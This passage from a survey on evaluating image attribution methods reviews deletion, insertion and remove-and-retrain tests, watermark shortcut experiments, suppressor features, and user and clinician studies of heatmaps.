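Their own method, RISE, hides random parts of the picture thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class with a high probability. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the scores were:

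| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion with a sliding square | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE had an advantage because it builds its maps from the network's responses to partly hidden pictures, and the tests use such pictures too.

The tests need a substitute for the missing pixels, and Petsiuk and colleagues warn that the substitute can create false evidence. If they restored an oval region on a plain canvas, the network might classify it as a balloon, so they used a blurred canvas for insertion. For deletion they used a constant pixel value, because the network could often infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

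The two tests also favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that deletion gives better scores to maps that highlight a small decisive region, while insertion gives better scores to maps that cover a wider area, because secondary regions help the network recognise an object in an otherwise blank image. The paper prefers deletion, which starts from a real image and at first stays close to it.

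Some recent methods search directly for regions that do well on such tests. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small set of regions that preserves the prediction when everything else is hidden. In one benchmark of two models that answer questions about pictures, intervening on these regions corrected 94 and 96 per cent of the hallucinated answers. This is useful in practice, but if a method searches for a high insertion score, that score is no longer independent evidence that its map is faithful.

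### Retraining after removal

The main objection to deletion is that a picture full of grey holes looks unlike anything in the training data. The predicted probability may fall because the removed pixels were evidence for the class or because the picture has become unusual.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network loses because pictures with removed pixels are unlike those it was trained on. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. A ResNet-50 that labelled 76.7 per cent of intact pictures correctly labelled only 0.5 per cent of the altered ones correctly. When they trained new networks on pictures altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.5 per cent. Most of the information had therefore survived, and the original network failed mainly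 because such pictures were unfamiliar to it.

Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a map for every training and test picture with the original network.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test pictures. The further it falls, the better the map.

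They trained five networks for each condition and compared 18 ways of computing maps on three collections of photographs. Their controls were random rankings and an edge detector, neither of which depends on the network.

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad all did worse than random rankings at every level of removal. But two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance over the noisy copies of the input.

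Part of the failure may come from how negative values are ranked. Squaring a single map's values before ranking them changes only where the negative values fall, because they are then ranked by size instead of at the bottom. With this change, the three basic methods did slightly better than random. Most of the gap to SmoothGrad-Squared remains unexplained, and Hooker and colleagues say they don't know why the two variants do so well.

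*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar divide on CIFAR-10. When Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks) ranked the pixels, accuracy didn't drop until 70 per cent of them were removed. Grad-CAM and several mask-based methods did much better.

### What retraining changes about the question

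Deletion tests which pixels one network's prediction depends on, while ROAR tests whether any network of the same design could learn the categories without the removed pixels. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more of a test of whether a method finds the key features of the data set.

ROAR can give a low score to a map that is right about the original network. Suppose the original network recognises horses only by a watermark, and the map correctly ranks the watermark first. A network retrained without the watermark learns to recognise the horses themselves, so accuracy hardly falls and the map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network has changed and that redundant features can hide each other's importance. They suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy at a later stage of removal, when the last of the redundant features disappears.

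*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that retraining also lets the new network learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a map highlights exactly the dog in an image, removing those pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole, which the network can learn to recognize.

A further problem concerns the shape of the removed area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two rankings that contain no information about any network, on photographs of 200 bird species. One removed scattered random pixels and the other a single random rectangle. The accuracy after retraining was:

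| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, unless the pixel is in the middle of a large removed region. Maps with large, smooth bright regions should therefore score better on ROAR, whatever the network does. Song and colleagues tested this by blurring the maps of several methods before removing pixels. Blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant of ROAR that removes pixels in a way meant to avoid giving clues.

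Blurring uses nothing but the map, so it can't add information about the network. In mathematical terms, if A is the map, k(A) the blurred map, Z the network and the method that produced the map, and X the picture, then

I(Z; k(A) | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another once X is known. Song and colleagues also construct a case in which all the information disappears and the score still improves. Each picture has two pixels that are black or white at random, and the label depends only on pixel 1. Half of the networks produce the map (2, 1) and half produce (1, 2). Removing the higher-ranked pixel leaves pixel 1 in place half of the time, so a retrained network can still do well on those pictures. Now replace both values with their sum and subtract a little from the second. Every map becomes (3, 2.9), pixel 1 always disappears, and a retrained network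 can only guess. The score is now perfect, although the map is the same for every network.

The inequality limits how much information a map contains, but it doesn't prove that blurring real maps makes them worse. A blurred map may still rank regions better than a speckled one, because averaging removes noise. The rectangles are stronger evidence of a bias, since they have no information to lose or clean up. The bias could also explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects.

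### The watermark on the horses

The best-known success of saliency maps was finding a shortcut that nobody had planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses accurately.

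Layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider in one photograph for the deep network, but the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. That corner contained a small line of text naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse photographs had such a tag, which had gone unnoticed even though the benchmark was widely used.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction of "horse" but barely changed the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's label from "car" to "horse". The researchers used the heatmap to choose where to edit, and the edits established that the Fisher vector classifier used the tag as a shortcut.

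The deep network in the comparison didn't use the tag, though people often retell this as a discovery about neural networks. It had a different shortcut, which Lapuschkin and colleagues missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye. They then sorted the network's heatmaps into clusters by computer, and one cluster of aeroplane pictures had high relevance at the borders, where software had added padding to make the pictures square. The padding in aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, like the sky, and changing it strongly affected the network's output.

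### A watermark that carries no information

The test on horse photographs had no control. If the method would have highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it, finding the tag was partly luck. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with controls.

They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the data set. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark covered part of 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures. In the balanced version, half the pictures in each category had the watermark, so it carried no information about the label. The last version had no watermarks. For each version, they trained small convolutional networks from five random starting points on each of five random splits of the data.

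They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher score for "dog" than it gives a random cat picture. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Training data | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

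The confounded networks did worse when the watermark stopped predicting the label, so they had learned the shortcut. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three.

Clark and colleagues then computed maps for every test picture with and without the watermark. They used deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (which approximates SHAP values with gradients) and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. For each map, they divided the average absolute attribution of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole picture. If attributions reveal shortcuts, this ratio should be much higher for the confounded networks than for the balanced ones.

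It was about 2 in pictures with the watermark and about 1 in pictures without it, for all three kinds of training. The table gives the share of the variation in the ratio (R²) that each factor explained:

| Method | Watermark present or absent | Confounded or balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% |
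| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% |

The watermark received slightly more attribution in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones. The difference was statistically significant but far too small to help anyone looking at a single map. The watermark received the most attribution in the networks trained without watermarks. An edge detector also responded to the watermark, and the watermark's presence explained 39 per cent of the variation in that response. Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend mainly on how conspicuous a feature is in the test picture.

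They repeated the experiment with the colours encoded in reverse, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures looked the same and the networks did equally well. But the watermark now lowered the ratio instead of raising it for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, and also for Integrated Gradients on the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more attribution.

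A second study, by Clark and colleagues, changed the brightness of whole pictures, using 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles encoded as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each category and brightened another quarter. The confounded networks' AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced pictures, so they relied heavily on brightness. Yet for four of the five methods, the share of attribution given to the lightness values rose and fell with the brightness of the test picture, whichever version the network was trained on. Only deconvolution behaved as hoped, giving lightness extra attribution in darkened and brightened pictures only for the confounded networks.

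These results are serious for anyone who uses default settings, but three details limit the conclusions. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP used a baseline of zero, so their results with reversed colours and in the lightness study largely reflect the baseline problem that Kindermans and colleagues found when they recoded the digits. Clark and colleagues also used absolute values, which hide whether the watermark counted for or against "dog". It should count towards "dog" in nearly every picture in a confounded network, but might count either way in a balanced one. Finally, the networks trained without watermarks did worse on pictures that had them (0.87 against 0.90 on balanced data), so the watermark evidently disturbed their predictions and some attribution to it was correct.

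A bright watermark in a heatmap is weak evidence that a network relies on the watermark as a shortcut. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that a VGG-16 network trained on the PASCAL photographs also gave the horse watermark high relevance, and treats this as confirmation that the network uses it. Given the experiment with cats and dogs, it would be better to also test the network with the watermark removed.

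### Why a good model uses an uninformative feature

Responding to the watermark may have helped the balanced networks, because a network that detects it can correct for it where it covers an animal. A feature that helps in this way without carrying any information about the category is called a suppressor.

A model with two pixels shows why the best model has to use one. Let y be 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and suppose that dogs have light coats and cats dark ones. The lighting, d, varies from picture to picture, has nothing to do with the animal, and averages 0 with a variance of 1. A pixel on the coat and a pixel on the wall behind it have the values

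x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d.

The wall pixel alone says nothing about the category, because the lighting is the same for cats and dogs. Now take a linear model with the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It misses y by

y − w₁(y + d) − w₂d = (1 − w₁)y − (w₁ + w₂)d.

With cats and dogs equally common, y also has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and it is independent of d. The average squared error is therefore

(1 − w₁)² + (w₁ + w₂)².

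The error is zero only if w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. The best model subtracts the wall pixel from the coat pixel, so the uninformative pixel's weight is as large in magnitude as the informative one's. If we force w₂ to be 0, the best choice is w₁ = 1/2, and the error rises to 1/2.

For a cat in bright light, with y = −1 and d = 2, the coat pixel has value 1 and the wall pixel has value 2. The score is −1, which is correct. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with marginal sampling attribute 1 to the coat and −2 to the wall. The map is therefore brightest on the wall, and the negative sign means the wall counts as evidence for "cat". Conditional sampling doesn't remove the problem, because the lighting helps predict the label once the coat's brightness is known.

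Removal tests give high scores to maps that highlight suppressors such as the wall pixel. Setting that pixel to zero changes the cat's score from −1 to 1 and its label to "dog", so a map that ranks the wall first does well on the deletion test. Clark and colleagues cite earlier work showing that faithfulness tests favour methods that highlight suppressors.

Hooker and colleagues' demonstration of ROAR shows the same effect. They created data with 16 features, of which only four depended on the label, and fitted a linear model. They removed the other 12 first, to represent the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they took as a false signal. But all 16 features shared a source of noise, and the best linear model uses the 12 to subtract that noise from the four, so removing them damaged the model. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative features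 began to disappear, because a new model could predict the label from those four alone. ROAR correctly identified the features that carried information about the label, but deletion without retraining was also correct in showing that the fitted model needed the other 12.

### What the model uses and what predicts the category

Defenders can reply that an attribution should report which features the model uses, whether or not those features predict the category. The model in the example does use the wall. A developer who plans to move the camera to a studio with a black wall needs to know this, and she would not learn it from a method that gave the wall a score of zero because the wall is uninformative.

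This is a good answer to the complaint about suppressors, and Clark and colleagues partly accept it, since they agree that attributions to suppressors may reflect what the model has learned. But they object that when a developer sees a bright watermark, the attribution doesn't show whether she should repair the model, which is usually what she wants to know. She should if the watermark is a shortcut, but if the model only subtracts it, a repair is unnecessary and could lower accuracy. She could often distinguish the two cases by counting how frequently the watermark occurs in each category.

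But the reply doesn't fully explain the results for cats and dogs. If attributions measured how much each network used the watermark, the balanced network should have relied on it about as much as the confounded one. The AUROC figures suggest that it didn't, though they describe performance over many pictures. A closer test would add the watermark to each picture, measure how much the class score changes, and compare that change with the attribution.

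### Shortcuts the user doesn't know about

Developers rarely know in advance which shortcut to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment designed around this problem. The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dog breeds, and planted a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in one category of each.

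To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they took pictures that lacked the signal and that the network assigned to other categories, added the signal, and counted how many switched to the planted category. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85 per cent switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10 per cent switched for every signal and category. They made maps with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, and compared them by structural similarity (SSIM).

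They made three comparisons:

- Known signal: does the spurious network's map for a picture with the signal match a map of the signal alone? The methods could detect the tag and the stripes, but did less well with the blurred background.
- Unknown signal: do the two networks' maps differ for pictures without the signal? If they look alike, nothing will alert the user. No method reliably revealed the spurious network.
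- False alarm: do the two networks' maps look alike for pictures with the signal? They could, so a user might accuse a normal network of using the tag.

The false alarms are consistent with what Clark and colleagues found four years later, using different pictures and mostly different methods. The unknown signal is a hard test for any heatmap, because a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. Even a visible difference between the maps might not help, since separately trained networks often have different maps anyway.

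Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. None of the explanations helped them detect the faulty models when they had not been warned about possible shortcuts. When they had been warned, there was evidence of a benefit only from an explanation that reports the influence of user-chosen concepts, and only when the shortcut relied on a visible signal.

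They advise using attributions to confirm a suspicion, by choosing pictures that contain the suspected signal and computing maps for the category associated with it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common scale for comparing different kinds of explanation on the same task. It is more optimistic, and its subtitle claims that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown shortcuts.

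### Benchmarks with a marked region

Other benchmarks mark the region that a correct map should highlight. Szczepankiewicz, Popowicz and colleagues (2023), in *Ground truth based comparison of saliency maps algorithms*, compared 13 methods on four data sets:

- traffic signs, half of them with a green rectangle in the bottom right corner, where the task was to detect the rectangle
- 481 drawings of toy characters, in which villains have yellow eyes and heroes white ones
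- photographs of red and green traffic lights
- 752 ImageNet photographs from 50 categories, with the object outlined by hand

If the marked region has p pixels, the score is the fraction of the map's p brightest pixels that fall inside it. For example, if the region has 200 pixels and contains 150 of the map's 200 brightest, the score is 0.75. A random map's score is about the fraction of the picture that the region covers, so the same score means less for a large object than for a small one such as a pair of eyes.

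The rectangle is the clearest of these tests, and the networks detected it with over 99 per cent accuracy. But half of the pictures have no rectangle, and it isn't obvious what a correct map should highlight when the evidence is that the rectangle is missing. The correct answer is less certain for the ImageNet photographs, because the networks may not have relied only on the object.

Clark and colleagues point out that planted features, even the rectangle, tend to stand out, so a method that highlights anything conspicuous will score well without showing what the network uses. They call for benchmarks in which the informative feature blends into its surroundings. An easier control is to run the method on a second network that has learned to ignore the rectangle. If the map still highlights the rectangle, the method's score on the first network is weak evidence that it shows what that network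 uses.

### Why the tests disagree

Guided backpropagation did worse than random pixels in ROAR, although it had found influential regions better than the plain gradient when Binder and colleagues blurred those regions without retraining. These results are compatible because Binder and colleagues removed patches and measured how much a fixed network needed them, whereas Hooker and colleagues removed individual pixels and measured how well a new network could do without them. A developer debugging an existing network should give more weight to tests without retraining, provided that the substitute for the missing pixels doesn't itself disturb the network.

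The results from the horse photographs seem to conflict more directly with the later experiments. Layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the tag for the classifier that used it and the horse for the one that didn't, whereas Clark and colleagues found almost no difference between networks that had learned a shortcut and those that hadn't. One possible reason is that Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two very different kinds of classifier on selected pictures, while Clark and colleagues compared networks of one design and averaged over 1,440 test pictures. The watermark on the cats and dogs also covered part of the upper half of the picture, where it could obscure the animal, so even a network that had no use for it as a clue might have needed to correct for it.

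Lapuschkin and colleagues also didn't face the hardest condition in Adebayo's experiment. They didn't know about the tag beforehand, but it was in the pictures they examined, and they could test their suspicion by moving it. A developer can do the same by computing maps for the training pictures, which must contain any shortcut the network has learned, and then editing whatever looks suspicious. She would still miss a shortcut that doesn't show up as a bright region, such as the blurred background.

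## What people learn and decide with attributions

A developer who suspects that a network relies on a watermark can edit it out of the picture and see whether the label changes. A doctor who sees a heatmap next to a diagnosis usually can't run that kind of test, so the map is useful to her only if it helps her predict what the network will do or notice its mistakes. Researchers can test whether maps help in these ways by comparing people who see them with people who don't.

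User studies of attributions measure whether people like a map, trust the model more after seeing it, or do better at a task with it. None of these effects guarantees the others. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) notes that user study results are often inconsistent across such measures.

### Predicting the network's next answer

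One test of understanding is to show people how a network labelled some pictures and ask what it will do with a new one. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave this task to 64 people with a technical background. Participants had to predict whether a VGG-16 network would detect a cat, or a horse, in each of 14 new photographs. For each one they saw 12 similar photographs from the training set. The network had correctly found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in the other three. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, of the 12 examples but not of the new photograph.

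People who saw the maps predicted 60.7 per cent of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for those who didn't (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one photograph out of 14, and the maps didn't make people more confident in their answers. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 71 per cent, more than either group, although participants couldn't have known this.

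Most of the participants' errors came from overestimating the network. Across both groups, they correctly predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to compare these cases.

The maps had a much clearer effect on what people thought the network responded to. Participants listed features they believed mattered. Things a map could highlight, such as legs or an outline, made up 83.9 per cent of the features listed with maps and 54.6 per cent of those listed without. For horses, people who had seen maps mentioned the tail and belly more often, and the background and colour less often.

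This could help or mislead. Poor contrast or lighting may cause an error, but these are properties of the whole image, so the map doesn't highlight any particular group of pixels for them. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps may draw attention away from such properties. The maps of missed animals were also nearly blank, so they gave participants little idea of why the network had missed them. Even someone who correctly learns that legs matter doesn't know how far the score would fall if a fence hid the legs.

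Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a larger version of this test in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants saw five pictures with the network's labels, usually with heatmaps, and then predicted the network's labels for seven new pictures without heatmaps. One group saw no heatmaps in either part. Another saw maps that marked whatever stood out in the picture, regardless of the network, to test whether any coloured overlay would help.

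Each of the three tasks had its own participants. The first used a network that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. Half of the pictures had wrong labels, so participants couldn't succeed by recognising the animals. The second used two families of leaves that non-experts can't distinguish by shape, and the third used kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard ResNet-50 often confuses. The table shows each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without maps. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

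| Maps shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Maps unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the last round with huskies and wolves, people who had learned from Grad-CAM maps predicted 84 per cent of the labels correctly, and people without maps predicted 63 per cent. This is good evidence that maps can help people find a shortcut. The best method changed with the task, perhaps because a coarse patch is enough to point to snow, while the veins and edges of a leaf need finer detail. No method helped with the foxes.

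Colin and colleagues found that the methods' scores on the deletion test didn't explain how much the maps helped people. If anything, methods with better scores were slightly less useful. The maps also helped less when the highlighted regions of the two categories looked more alike. This fits Rudin's objection, since a bright patch on a fox's ear doesn't show what about the ear matters. The evidence is a correlation across three tasks that also differ in other ways, so it supports this explanation without establishing it.

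### Deciding whether a label is right

In practice, people more often have to decide whether to accept a label than to predict one. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this decision by showing 320 people a picture with a network's label and confidence, and asking whether the label was correct. Some saw nothing else. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from a learned-mask method, three training pictures from the predicted category that the network treated as most similar, or a heatmap from a separate program that marks the most conspicuous object without using the classifier.

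About half of the participants judged pictures from all of ImageNet's categories, and the other half judged pictures of dog breeds. In each set, the network had labelled a third of the pictures correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third. The rest contained tiny changes that the researchers had made to fool it.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
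| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Learned mask | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Someone who rejected every label would have been right about two thirds of the time, which is better than any group did on the dog images. On ImageNet, people shown similar pictures did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM. On the dog images, people shown either similar pictures or learned masks did significantly worse than people shown only the model's confidence.

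Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for unaltered pictures in their usual proportions, where most labels are correct. On ImageNet, a computer that accepted every label above a fixed level of confidence was right 80.8 per cent of the time, and people who saw only the confidence were right 84.8 per cent of the time. Adding a heatmap raised people's accuracy to as much as 88.8 per cent. All three kinds of heatmap helped, including the one that did not depend on the classifier, and people using them beat the computer by six to eight points. The benefit may therefore have come from looking harder at the object rather than from learning anything about the network.

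With ordinary pictures of dogs, the computer alone reached 81.1 per cent. People shown only its confidence or any kind of heatmap did worse, and only the group shown similar pictures did better, at 82.9 per cent. Most participants didn't know the breeds, so a patch of colour on a dog's body gave them little to check. Heatmaps didn't seem to work well for machine learning experts either. Among 11 researchers tested on ImageNet, the five with Grad-CAM averaged 68 per cent and the six with similar pictures 77 per cent, although these groups are very small.

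Researchers often rate a saliency map by how well it matches a box around the object. These scores wouldn't have predicted the map's usefulness here, since their correlation with people's accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22.

### Liking a map and trusting the model

Many papers that propose a new method still rely on ratings. In the ShapBPT study, for example, students ranked four maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision, and whether it made them trust the classification. A high trust rating is desirable only if the classification is correct.

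Tasks with a correct answer are an improvement, but their value depends on what participants have to answer. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people were asked to name an object from a heatmap and the part of the picture that it left visible. This tests whether people can recognise the object from that part, but the network may rely on something else. After learning the correct label, the participants also chose the heatmap they considered clearest and most accurate, although they couldn't check its accuracy. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people had to say which of several objects in a picture the model was focusing on. This tests the map more directly, but it doesn't show whether anyone could predict the model's behaviour afterwards.

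*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) separates these questions better. Participants learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify charts of values over time, with heatmaps drawn over them. The researchers had set which part of each chart determined the AI's answer, so they could vary how much of that part the heatmap highlighted, from 100 down to 55 per cent. They recorded participants' predictions during the task and asked for their opinions at the end.

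Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. But trust can rise for a bad model as well as a good one. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports that people's greater trust and sense of understanding partly explained why they relied too much on an AI system.

Preferences can be just as misleading when people prefer no explanation. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study in which 16 spine surgeons, radiologists and other medical professionals assessed 18 difficult X-ray cases. They preferred a plain yes or no from the computer to Grad-CAM heatmaps, because the heatmaps often led them to disagree with it. But disagreement is good for the patient when the computer is wrong, so this preference doesn't show that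 the heatmaps were unhelpful.

### Doctors, heatmaps and wrong advice

Doctors might use a heatmap to find the sign of disease that led to a diagnosis. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared chest X-ray heatmaps from seven methods with human experts' judgements of where the disease was. According to *AutoSIGHT* (2025), Grad-CAM located the disease best, but all seven methods did quite poorly against the experts. A map that matches the experts poorly is a bad guide for a doctor who wants to know where to look, even if it is faithful to the network.

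Seven radiologists criticized a model's explanations in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), which concerns a muscle disease. They described the highlighted areas as "very broad and generic" and noticed that some maps marked the wrong places. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. These opinions don't show how often the model was wrong or whether the radiologists would have caught its errors.

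*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of an AI system's advice but followed it anyway. Dratsch and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice by having 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong suggestion from a supposed AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

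In a randomised study published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps could warn doctors in such cases. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure, and some of the predictions the clinicians saw came from systematically biased models. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when shown alone and by 9.1 points when shown with heatmaps, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The heatmaps didn't reliably protect the clinicians from the bias, but there is no sign here that they made matters worse. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) presents the 9.1-point drop as evidence that explanations can do harm, but the relevant comparison is with the drop from biased predictions alone.

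Some results are more favourable. In a 2024 study of X-rays by Prinster and colleagues, which *Assessing the Real-World Utility* also summarises, radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to image features than with explanations based on typical examples. Nguyen and colleagues had found the opposite for everyday objects. The radiologists who saw image features were also more receptive to the AI's advice, which helps only when the advice is good. This comparison doesn't show how well doctors would do without explanations.

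### A circuit board and a marker

The best example of a map that taught people something comes from cardiology. To adjust a patient's pacemaker, staff must know who made it, because each manufacturer's devices need different equipment. Howard, Fisher and colleagues (2019), in *Cardiac Rhythm Device Identification Using Neural Networks*, trained a network to recognise 45 groups of pacemakers and similar devices on chest X-rays. It named the manufacturer correctly for 99.6 per cent of 225 new images, compared with a median accuracy of 72 per cent for five cardiologists using a published flow chart.

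Howard and colleagues then computed gradient maps. For the AT500 pacemaker, the maps were brightest around a circuit-board component that the other models don't have. In the paper, they show readers four X-rays of two kinds of pacemaker and ask which ones match. They then reveal the component, and once you know where to look, the two kinds are easy to tell apart.

The researchers didn't measure how many readers could do this before and after seeing the maps, so it is a demonstration rather than a trial. But it is convincing because readers don't have to trust the map. They can see on the X-rays that the component is present in one device and absent in the other.

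Attributions succeeded for similar reasons with the covid-19 models that relied on the marker of a portable X-ray machine. The marker is compact and recognisable, and a radiologist knows that it isn't a sign of disease. In both cases, an expert could work out what the network's evidence was by seeing where it was in the image. Location isn't enough when the highlighted region is a fox's ears, because both foxes have them.

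In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), most of the senior radiologists considered bias in the training data important, but only half agreed that explainable models could reveal it.

### How experts explain a picture

Experts rarely use heatmaps to explain images to one another. In *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022) looked through medical journals and bird guides and found arrows with labels, but no heatmaps except in articles about deep learning. They also recorded experts at work, including a birdwatcher who identified a Bell's vireo. He circled its legs and said they were thicker than a warbler's, then circled the bill and the faint markings around the eye. He named the grey vireo as the species most likely to cause confusion and explained how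 it differs. He drew the kind of contrast that Lipton and Miller describe, and gave a location and a property for each part of his argument.

Pazzani and colleagues asked 21 expert birdwatchers to rate labelled arrows and Grad-CAM maps as explanations, on a scale from 1 to 7. The arrows had a median rating of 7 for emphasising the right parts of the bird, and the maps had a median of 3. The median ratings for whether the birdwatchers would recommend the explanation to help identify the bird were 6.5 for the arrows and 2 for the maps.

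A second study measured learning rather than preferences. In it, 336 students had to learn to distinguish pairs of similar species, such as two kinds of grebe. They all saw the correct answer after each guess. One group also saw labelled arrows, and another saw heatmaps that the researchers had drawn by hand over the same features. Students moved on once they got nine out of ten birds right.

Students who saw labelled arrows needed significantly fewer attempts than the others. Those who saw heatmaps did no better than those who saw only the answer. An unfaithful attribution method can't explain the heatmap result, because the researchers drew the heatmaps to mark the right features. The labels probably explain why the arrows helped, although the study didn't test arrows without labels. It also tested how well people learn about birds, not how well they learn how a network classifies them.

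A map that correctly shows a developer what her network uses can still leave out something a student needs to learn. Pazzani and colleagues trained two networks on the same photographs with different random starting weights. Birdwatchers use two marks to identify the species in their example, but each network's Grad-CAM map highlighted only one of them. A student would need to learn both.

### Advice for pathologists

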